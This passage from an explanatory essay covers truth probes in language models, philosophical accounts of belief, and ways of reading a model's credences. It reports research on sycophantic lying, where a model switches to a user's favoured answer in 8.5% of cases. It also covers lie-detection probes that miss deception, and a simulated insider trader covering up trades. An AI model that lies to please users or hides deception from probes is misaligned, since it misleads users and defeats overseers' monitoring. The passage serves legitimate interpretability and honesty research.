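L = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (1 − p(xᵢ⁺) − p(xᵢ⁻))² + min{p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻)}² ].

The first term penalises the probe if its two outputs don't add up to 1. The second keeps it from satisfying the first by outputting 0.5 every time. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give almost none. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that training therefore pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1 however uncertain the model is, so the outputs can't be read as the model's degrees of belief.

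Burns and colleagues reported accuracies that were often above 80%, and slightly better on average than the models' own answers. But accuracy was only 62.1% on GPT-J, the only model in their study with the decoder-only design of the GPT series. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple sentences and their negations in LLaMA 30b, the probes reached a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. Most had learned which sentence of the pair contained the negation. At the last layer, their average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann had used Burns and colleagues' step for hiding the grammatical difference from the probe, but it did not work on these sentences.

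Hiding the negation better might fix that, but not the logical problem that Levinstein and Herrmann raise. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" can therefore satisfy the formula just as well as one that detects truth. Checking more probability laws would exclude some of these alternatives, but many would remain.

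### Truth separated from polarity

Marks and Tegmark got better results by training probes on labelled statements about cities together with their negations. The probes then classified negated translations, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", with 96% accuracy for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and 99% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Probes trained only on the affirmative city statements classified the negated versions of those statements with 75% accuracy for the smaller model and 37% for the larger.

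High scores like these could come from clues in the wording. Garg (2026), an independent researcher, tested this in the preprint *How High Is 0.6?* by training classifiers on the letters and words of the same statements, without a language model. These classifiers scored 97% to 99% on sentences like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", because the number words reveal the answer. A high probe score on those sentences alone would therefore be very weak evidence that the probe detects truth. But a wording classifier trained on number comparisons scored 49% on Spanish translations, which is about chance, while Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 97%. On the negated translations, wording alone gave 50%. Garg's check rules out only fairly simple clues, but it makes these two results hard to attribute to phrasing.

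Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation of why training on both kinds of sentence helps. They describe the activations for a statement as approximately

**a** ≈ μ + τ **t**_G + τp **t**_P.

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction **t**_G points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-dependent direction **t**_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

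The negation failure follows from this formula with a little algebra. In affirmative sentences, the true and false averages differ by 2(**t**_G + **t**_P), so a difference-of-means probe that trains only on these will use the direction **t**_G + **t**_P. In negated sentences, the averages differ by 2(**t**_G − **t**_P). How well the probe separates them depends on

(**t**_G + **t**_P)·(**t**_G − **t**_P) = |**t**_G|² − |**t**_P|².

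If the two vectors are equally long, this is zero and the probe cannot separate true negated sentences from false ones. If **t**_P is longer, the probe reverses the two labels.

Bürger and colleagues separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98 using **t**_G alone. The direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, none of which were in the data used to find it. Their full classifier, which takes polarity into account, was 94% accurate both on factual statements and on lies that the model itself produced in more realistic scenarios. They found a similar pair of directions in several model families, including in the base version of LLaMA3-8B, so post-training is not needed to produce them.

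Bürger and colleagues examined a single layer in each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative city statements classified new ones almost perfectly. But on negated statements, the probes from layer 4 to layer 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes in the middle layers handled negation well.

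This is roughly what the formula predicts. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-dependent one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the earlier study had examined a layer partway through this transition. If the city results generalize, an early-layer probe would classify "The Earth does not orbit the Sun" as true and a later one would classify it as false. The early layers may represent something like the association between the two names, before later layers combine it with "not".

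Poulis and colleagues also tested harder statements, such as that exactly two cities in a list of five were in Germany. Probes trained on such statements reached an AUROC of only 0.82, and probes trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on the longer lists. The pattern was similar for arithmetic. A probe trained on sums with one operation averaged 0.96 on simple facts, but a probe trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the models' own answers, so it isn't clear how to interpret the low scores, since a model that hasn't worked out the count has no correct verdict for a probe to find.

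### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Most of these experiments concern plain facts. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a much wider range on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They collected statements of five types:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
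- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, in which the model judges an action to be wrong or not wrong

Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the first four sets, about 1,200 statements each, which were then filtered by hand. The ethical set consists of 4,000 short examples from an existing dataset.

A logistic regression probe trained on any one type of statement worked well on the other four. One type was fiction, and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" isn't true of the world, so the probes must be detecting something broader than factual accuracy, perhaps whether a statement is correct within the relevant body of text.

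Ying and colleagues then tested two kinds of lying. For the first, they asked the model multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and medicine, then asked the same questions again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular option. In 8.5% of cases the model switched to the user's answer, which they call sycophantic lying. They paired each of these cases with one that had the same question and biography, but in which the expert favoured the model's original answer.

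For the second kind, expectation-inverted lying, they asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and then supplied true and false statements as its replies. They labelled the *true* statements as lies because the user now expects falsehoods.

Probes trained on the five types of truth did barely better than chance on both sets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The labels alone can't explain this. Ying and colleagues repeated the sycophancy test using only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so that every sycophantic answer was false and every honest one true, and got similar results. The inverted set's labels are reversed, so a probe that tracked literal truth should have scored near 0 on it. The score of 0.55 suggests that the request to pretend disturbs the signal itself. A probe trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five types, which would fit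 with its having partly learned literal truth with the labels swapped.

The results of Poulis and colleagues suggest that some of the failure on the sycophancy set may also be due to how its answers differ from the training statements, rather than to sycophancy. The answers are letters, and checking one often means solving a technical problem, while the training statements were mostly simple sentences.

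Either way, the activations contain the missing information, since probes trained on either kind of lying scored above 0.95 on new examples of the same kind. A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as the best specialised probe. These domains included some earlier tests of deception, such as one in which a simulated insider trader covers up his trades.

Ying and colleagues take this as evidence for a "truthfulness spectrum", in which general and specialised truth directions exist side by side. They trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first five directions all worked across the domains. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that worked in one domain and were close to chance in the rest.

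The jointly trained probe is weaker evidence for a single general signal than it may appear. If one direction separates true from false facts and another separates sycophantic from honest answers, a weighted sum of the two may do well on both tasks, even if the model never combines these directions. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility.

They also compared the directions geometrically. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It predicted how well a probe would transfer to another domain with an R² of only 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They got an R² of 0.98 with a version called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

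cos_Σ(**w**_A, **w**_B) = **w**_AᵀΣ**w**_B / (√(**w**_AᵀΣ**w**_A) · √(**w**_BᵀΣ**w**_B)).

**w**_A and **w**_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary noticeably in fewer than 100 of them. Two probes can look dissimilar because their weights differ greatly in the other dimensions, yet give almost the same scores.

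The formula is mathematically the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the near-perfect fit less remarkable. If one probe classifies that data well, another with similar scores usually will too. But the comparison is still a reason for caution about earlier work that inferred separate kinds of truth from low cosine similarity. The same caution applies to Poulis and colleagues' finding that asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact makes the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the one without the question, because they used ordinary cosine similarity. Their transfer tests are better evidence that the prompt matters, since performance on simple facts dropped sharply at some layers.

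Post-training seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on four of the truth types detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the post-trained version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic than base models. That is speculative, since they show only that the two changes occur together. In two Qwen models, Ying and colleagues found the shift only when they constrained the probe's weights more strongly.

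### Whether the model uses these directions

As with Othello-GPT, an intervention is needed to show that a model uses the information a probe extracts. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate why with a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster predicts the market correctly by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe the correct forecasts or act on them.

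Marks and Tegmark got LLaMA-2 models to treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by altering activations along the truth directions they had found. The difference-of-means directions influenced the output more than those from other kinds of probe. This is good evidence that the directions affect how a model judges a statement, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same signal when writing its own answer.

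Ying and colleagues tested something closer to that, using the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Then they steered the model, adding a multiple of a truth direction to its activations at layer 15, and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

On average, the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05, which makes the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. The effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and very small when it favoured the wrong one. Steering therefore changed the model's confidence slightly but did not reliably correct its mistakes.

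The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the general direction, because the questions were purely factual and that direction came from data that included sycophancy. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one, so a domain-specific direction has no advantage if it comes from the wrong domain.

On this evidence, researchers can decode much information about truth from a model's activations, and some of that information affects the model's output. Nobody has shown that one general truth signal drives a model's answers, and the steering results are mild evidence against it. A probe trained only on plain facts and used for lie detection will probably miss cases where a model is giving in to a user. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most varied data possible, and warn that the probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

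All the models in these experiments are open, have at most 70 billion parameters, and are well behind today's leading systems. Poulis and colleagues tested none above 9 billion. Size could affect the results, since Marks and Tegmark found that "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter one. A frontier model might have a more unified representation of truth than any of these, but that is uncertain, because the score on negated statements about cities was 75% in the smaller model and only 37% in the larger.

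## Whether representing truth amounts to believing

A printed encyclopedia contains the information that the Earth orbits the Sun, and nobody thinks the encyclopedia believes it. A truth probe that classified every sentence correctly as true or false would show that a language model contains such information too. Whether the model believes anything depends on what else belief requires. Philosophers disagree about those requirements, and therefore about what evidence would settle the question.

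### Three accounts of belief

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that believing a proposition means having an internal state that represents it and has the right effects on the rest of the system. A woman who believes it is raining, and wants to stay dry, takes an umbrella. A state that represented rain but never affected what she inferred or did wouldn't be a belief. On this account, a language model has a belief only if the state a probe reads also helps to produce the model's answers in the way a belief would.

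Dispositionalists instead hold that someone believes that the Earth orbits the Sun if she is disposed to act as though it does. A model that gave the right answer in a quiz but planned a space mission as though the Earth were motionless would fail this test, whatever a probe of its internal states found. Goldstein and Levinstein treat this view as closely related to interpretationism, which attributes beliefs wherever they best explain a system's complex behaviour. Interpretationists think that nothing can have beliefs without desires, or desires without beliefs. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief, and one's other beliefs, were true. A model with an excellent representation of truth but no goals would therefore believe nothing.

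The philosopher Grace Helton adds that a believer must be able to change her mind. As Goldstein and Levinstein present her argument, believers are obliged to give up a belief when the evidence against it is strong, and nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. A deployed model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, which seems to rule out belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model's activations change in response to evidence in the prompt. At most, Helton's argument would show that models lack standing beliefs, the kind people keep while asleep. Models could still have beliefs that are active during a conversation.

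### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Economists can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by offering her a choice of bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this is harder with a model, which can't collect winnings and may not want them. But researchers can read and alter everything inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein had already shown that probes fail on negated sentences, and they now propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a different degree.

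Accuracy means that the state is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein require it because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on deliberately false text could be justified and wrong, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Accuracy can be tested only on settled questions, such as the location of Paris, and not on whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. The general truth direction that Bürger and colleagues found meets the criterion, while the probes that contrast-consistent search produced for simple sentences do not.

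Coherence requires the extracted beliefs to be roughly consistent with one another, or to obey the laws of probability if they come in degrees. Rewording shouldn't change the result, so "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should be classified the same way. The method must also work on combinations, such as two sentences joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's credences in "even" and "odd" add up to 1. The direction from Bürger and colleagues did well here because it carried over to statements joined by "and" or "or" and to German translations. A probe on an early layer that marks both "The Earth orbits the Sun" and "The Earth does not orbit the Sun" as true fails badly.

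Incoherent results from probes are hard to interpret. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes training several probes on several related statements at once, on the hypothesis that a model's beliefs come from a bundle of heuristics that sometimes conflict. If every probe assigns a 50% probability to a coin landing heads, the model has a coherent but uncertain belief. If the probes remain incoherent after training, the model may have no belief, or the probes may not have captured the right heuristics.

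Uniformity means that one way of reading the state works across subjects. The smaller LLaMA-2 model fell short on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. Probes that Ying and colleagues trained on one type of truth worked on the other types but failed on sycophantic lies. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include this criterion largely to help the people doing the measuring. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. Whether a model meets the criterion can also change as methods improve, since a researcher who knew where to look for each kind of sentence could read a state that now looks scattered.

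The last criterion, use, requires the model to draw on the state in the way a believer would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. Use is difficult to test in general because the effect of a belief depends on the believer's goal. True beliefs help an honest speaker and a liar equally, but lead them to say different things.

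Othello-GPT clearly uses its internal representation of the board, though this represents discs on squares rather than the truth of sentences. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes experiments with a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on a task involving hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step. An ideal observer tracks the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. A linear probe could read these probabilities accurately from the model's activations, but interventions failed completely, even when the researchers replaced the whole activation vector instead of only the part the probe relied on.

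Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria together. They trained linear probes on single attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer, and on the activations that pass from layer to layer. Large models strongly met the accuracy criterion, and steering along the probe directions reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was moderate. The truth directions were consistent across domains when the training data were diverse. Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single heads particularly encouraging and concluded that models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, including a minimal functionalism. Functionalists identify a belief by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of.

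This is the most favourable evidence so far, but two of the results are weaker than they sound. Like the general direction from Ying and colleagues, a probe trained on diverse data may combine several separate signals, and so look uniform when the model is not. And a reliable change in behaviour is less than Herrmann and Levinstein ask for. They expect a model with truer beliefs to do better at its tasks, but when Ying and colleagues steered a model towards truth, its answers hardly improved.

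### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that a state could meet all four criteria without being a belief. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. For example, a defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his case. She draws conclusions from that assumption, keeps her statements consistent with it and acts on it, even though she may believe he is guilty.

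Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. The lawyer, for example, stops treating her client as honest when he asks to borrow money. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to detect this difference. They have a similar worry about fragmented belief, the idea that a person's beliefs can differ with the context that calls them up. They propose starting from behaviour, observed across many contexts with different evidence and stakes, and using internal methods alongside it.

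The criticism is fair to existing experiments, which mostly read activations over isolated sentences, but it doesn't show that probes are the wrong tool. Researchers could read the same truth direction while raising the stakes or adding evidence, and Friedman and Duede themselves describe designing suitable data as an unsolved research task. Relying on behaviour alone has the opposite weakness, because an assistant that agrees with a user's mistake looks the same whether it has changed its mind or is only playing along.

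### Acting on a belief

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether models have stable enough dispositions to act. One reason for doubt is that a language model only produces text. They answer that some models control robots, and that one of these, Google's PaLM-E, could pick out a bag of crisps on request. More importantly, they see no reason why a human who could act only through text would lack beliefs.

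Text also allows fairly complex behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues (2024) with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The GPT-3 version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the responder, but the GPT-4 version did not. Coding agents are better evidence of complex behaviour, since they divide a large job into parts, write code, run tests and revise the plan when something breaks. An interpretationist can easily describe such an agent as having beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's specification.

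Goldstein and Levinstein list three complications. The user sets the agent's goal, each session starts without memory of the last, and training may have produced a patchwork of shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. The first two seem to be weak objections to attributing beliefs to the agent. An accountant whose employer chose the task still has beliefs about the accounts, and a person with severe amnesia still has beliefs. The third is more serious, because an interpretationist needs the behaviour to make sense as the pursuit of some goal.

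As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. The argument has the advantage of starting from descriptions that most users accept rather than from a disputed theory of mind. Its force depends largely on what counts as answering. An automated phone line can answer questions about opening hours without believing anything, so answering in that sense does not imply belief. Answering does imply belief if it means telling someone what one takes to be true, but a sceptic will deny that models answer questions in this sense.

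Cappelen and Dever can reply that the phone line lacks nearly everything else that goes with belief and desire. Their account of desire, as Friedman and Duede report it, is holistic, and a system desires something if it meets enough of a list of conditions. These include being disposed to bring the thing about, feeling pleasure when it seems to have happened and attending to information that bears on it. On such an account, a model could lack pleasure and still have desires. But checking how many of the conditions a model meets takes the same kind of evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein find inconclusive.

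Asking a model about its reasons is of limited help. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) gave models pairs of options described by graded attributes, then compared the attribute a model named as most important with the one that drove its choices. The choices were systematic enough to predict, but the stated reasons only partly matched the choices.

### Keeping a log of a model's thoughts

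Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a way to avoid much of this dispute. Belief and desire are propositional attitudes, or attitudes toward a proposition. Chalmers defines a broader class of *generalised* propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat can plausibly represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70 without believing or wanting anything in the ordinary sense. Researchers could therefore study what a model represents and aims at without first deciding whether it has a mind.

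He argues that they need whole propositions, because a list of active concepts leaves out too much. A system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". They also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since a system that predicts a war is very different from one that aims to bring it about.

The long-term goal is what Chalmers calls thought logging, in which a program takes the computational facts about an AI system and lists its propositional attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log would be impossible, because anyone who believes p is arguably also disposed to believe "p or q" for every q. He therefore suggests logging only active judgements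 or the most significant attitudes. For an assistant playing Aristotle, a good log might list both the judgement that the Earth orbits the Sun and the goal of answering as Aristotle would.

No current method comes close to producing such a log. An ordinary probe must be trained separately for each proposition, and the researcher must already know the truth. Feng and colleagues (2024) got somewhat further by combining probes for names, probes for countries and a method for detecting which name goes with which country, which let them read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Sparse autoencoders find millions of concepts without labels, but mostly not the propositions those concepts form. Reasoning models write their intermediate steps in sentences, which look almost like a ready-made log, but Chalmers notes that these steps are often an inaccurate or incomplete record of what happens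 inside the model.

A conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, raises a problem that better methods might not solve. W. V. O. Quine and Davidson argued that incompatible interpretations of a speaker can fit all the evidence equally well. For example, an assistant that agrees with a user that the Sun orbits the Earth may believe the claim and aim to be honest, or disbelieve it and aim to please. If nothing decides between such interpretations, there is no unique log to recover, and a thought logger's output will partly depend on its designers' choices. The abstract concludes that interpretationists must either find stricter constraints or give up their view.

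In the example, the second interpretation becomes much more plausible if the model's activations represent the user's claim as false and editing them changes the answer. According to the abstract, internal organisation is part of the evidence, but a choice between interpretations can still remain. This seems right, because no experiment so far has fully separated "true" from "widely accepted". Still, an interpreter who can rule out all but two or three interpretations has learned something about the model.

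### Answers that change with the prompt

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. A slight change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer. If a model's internal states don't guide its behaviour consistently across prompts, that is a problem for representationalists as well as interpretationists.

They sketch two replies. The first is that each session may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that one wants to write a poem and another wants to win at chess. The danger is that if every rewording also created a new agent, no inconsistency would count as evidence against belief. The second reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its varying answers show a gap between what it believes and what it says. Researchers can test this reply, because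 if it is right, the internal reading of a proposition should stay the same while the answer changes.

Editing a fact in a model is another way to test how far a belief reaches. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues (2022) located the part of GPT-J that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Such a model can be edited to answer "Rome", and it then also advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" does not bring up the Eiffel Tower, although it would for a person who really believed the tower was there. The edit changes more than one phrase but misses obvious consequences. This one-way recall does not by itself show that the fact was artificially inserted, since Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on "A is B" can fail to learn "B is A".

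In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026), larger size alone did not make models more consistent either. The study used multiple-choice questions on which every option was correct, so a model could not fail through ignorance. Further training on code and mathematics did make models more consistent, but those models also made more logical errors.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats stability as a matter of degree and examines how a model's beliefs relate to one another and which are most likely to change with new information. The models showed little exact coherence on statements that were true, false or neither. The paper argues that approximate coherence is still worth measuring, because nobody trained these models to keep a consistent set of probabilities over everything they represent.

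*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) provides the best evidence that a steadier state can underlie a model's unstable answers. It treats a belief as a hidden quantity that any single output reflects only noisily. The researchers put the same case to a model in several different prompts, estimated the underlying belief from all the responses, and tested whether the model's behavior was coherent with that estimate. The cases involved screening patients for chronic kidney disease, playing Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify secret enemies, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. The researchers conclude that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting highly capable models, at least in settings like these. This strongly supports the interpretationist view, though a representationalist would still want to know which internal state the estimate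 corresponds to.

How much instability matters therefore depends on what changes. Chalmers suggests that a model which consistently gives the same wrong answer has a false belief, and that one whose verdict depends on the prompt makes different judgements at different times. If trivial rewording flips both the answer and the internal reading, the model seems to have no settled belief on that question under any of the three accounts. People also lack settled beliefs on some questions, and their survey answers can change with the wording, but nobody concludes that they believe nothing. On the dispositional account, a model has a good claim to believe that the Earth orbits the Sun if it says so however a user phrases the plain question and relies on this when it plans or calculates, even if its answers on harder topics vary. Changes between sessions count mainly against human-like belief, which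 belongs to one lasting individual who remembers what she thought yesterday and can be held to it.

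## What a model's probabilities are about

Someone who believes that it will rain may be nearly certain or only fairly confident, and this degree of belief is called a credence. Researchers can often read the probabilities that a language model computes, but these are predictions about words, and inferring credences from them requires further assumptions.

### The capital of Australia

Consider a model that receives the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and gives its possible replies these purely illustrative probabilities:

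| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.55 |
| "The capital is the city of Canberra" | 0.15 |
| "Sydney" | 0.10 |
| Text that gives no answer, such as another quiz question | 0.20 |

The most likely reply has a probability of 0.55, but the second reply expresses the same proposition, and together they come to 0.70. Leaving out the last row shows how the model divides its answers, regardless of how often it fails to answer, and gives 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10) = 0.875. The same predictions therefore give three candidates for the model's credence that Canberra is the capital.

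Length also affects the probability of a text, though being long doesn't make a true sentence less credible. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, calculate that a sequence of 50 words, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of about 0.000014.

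If we add the words "My uncle wrongly insists that it is" after the question, the probability of "Sydney" might rise from 0.10 to 0.80, and that of "Canberra" might fall almost to zero, without any change in which city the model represents as the capital. The new probabilities may even be a sign that the model has the right answer, since "wrongly" counts against "Canberra" only if Canberra is correct. Adding up the probabilities of replies with the same meaning doesn't help, because every wording of "Sydney" becomes more likely. To read a credence from these probabilities, we must also know whether the reply would assert the proposition or attribute it to somebody else.

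### Three ways to ask how sure a model is

Keeling and Street argue that researchers usually mean a model's confidence scores to describe real credences, or degrees of belief, though they could treat the scores simply as useful numbers. Many researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and good calibration doesn't establish this, because a model could achieve it just by imitating a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that models have credences. Truth probes don't settle whether they do, because a state that separates true from false statements may not come in degrees.

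Even if models do have credences, Keeling and Street doubt that any of the three usual methods measures them.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is and take the number it gives. Keeling and Street object that a program draws the reply at random from the model's probabilities, so the number is only one of several that could have come out. This seems a minor problem by itself, since researchers can average repeated answers. The noise also varies a lot between models. Jhang (2026) put the same questions to models twice in *Hearsay or Fact?*, and the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but by only 2.3 for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. A more serious worry is that a model, having learned to imitate human language, may give the number that a person would be likely to write.

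A second method is to ask the question many times and count the answers. If the model says "Canberra" in 95 of 100 trials, researchers infer a credence of about 0.95. Keeling and Street point out that the count depends on a setting called temperature, which the user can choose. The network gives each token k a score xₖ, and the program converts the scores into probabilities by

pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T),

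where T is the temperature. Suppose for simplicity that "Canberra" and "Sydney" are the only possible tokens and have probabilities of 0.875 and 0.125 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, "Canberra" rises to 0.98, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.73. The model's weights are the same in all three cases, so its credence should be the same too. Some programs also discard the less likely tokens before drawing, which can make the model say "Canberra" every time.

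Keeling and Street suggest avoiding these distortions by discarding nothing and using the temperature from training, typically 1. But they see no positive reason why the frequencies should match the model's credences. Their doubt seems fair, because a person who is 70% sure that Australia's capital is Canberra will normally say "Canberra" every time rather than seven times in ten. Post-training also weakens the case for T = 1, since it shifts the probabilities toward answers that earn high ratings.

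The third method is to ask "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and read the probability of the token "Yes". The difficulty is relating these token probabilities to credences, which apply to propositions. Millière and Buckner call this the bridging problem and describe it as intractable. Keeling and Street consider three principles for relating the two, which correspond to the three numbers in the Canberra example. Let s be a prompt asking whether X is true, and let Y and N be the sets of tokens that mean yes and no.

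- **Simple:** cr(X) = p("Yes" | s)
- **Additive:** cr(X) = Σ_{t∈Y} p(t | s)
- **Normalised:** cr(X) = Σ_{t∈Y} p(t | s) / [Σ_{t∈Y} p(t | s) + Σ_{t∈N} p(t | s)]

The simple principle leaves out "yes", "sure" and "absolutely". The additive principle counts them, but the model also gives some probability to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the totals for yes and no don't add up to 1. The normalised principle removes the irrelevant tokens, but it also removes "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which do express an attitude to X. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, it isn't clear how to combine them, because a word's probability and its meaning are different measures of confidence.

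This last objection may matter little in practice, since a prompt that allows only "Yes" or "No" should leave little probability for "probably". Keeling and Street's other objection is harder to avoid. A model can give "Yes" different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", even though both questions are about the same proposition. Researchers could average over many wordings but would still, Keeling and Street say, have to explain why the average should reveal a credence.

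### Semantic entropy and contrastive likelihood

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to separate uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about how to phrase it. A program samples several answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. It then adds up the probability P(C) of each group C and computes

SE = −Σ_C P(C) log₂ P(C).

The result is 0 if every answer means the same thing and grows as the answers spread over more meanings. In the Canberra example, excluding the text that gives no answer, the three replies have an entropy of 1.20 bits when counted separately. Grouping the two that name Canberra reduces the entropy to 0.54 bits, so more than half of the apparent uncertainty was about wording.

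This deals with synonyms but not with the rest of the bridging problem. A model has a semantic entropy of 0 whether it always answers "Sydney" or always answers "Canberra". The group probabilities still depend on the temperature and the prompt. For example, after the words about the uncle, nearly all of a model's continuations could name Sydney, which would make its semantic entropy very low.

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, reverse the question. They don't ask the model whether a claim is true. They measure how probable the words of the claim are after a description of factual statements, z₁, and again after a description of non-factual statements, z₀. The evidence for a claim y is the difference

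E(y) = log q(y | z₁) − log q(y | z₀),

where q is the model's probability for the text. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true is then roughly

σ(E(y) + log(π₁/π₀)).

Here π₁ and π₀ are the shares of true and false claims expected in advance, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, as in a truth probe. In the example of the uncle's opinion, context changed the probability of a word without changing the facts. Contrastive likelihood uses this effect by keeping the words fixed and changing the context. A rare name in a claim lowers both likelihoods, and the subtraction cancels much of that effect.

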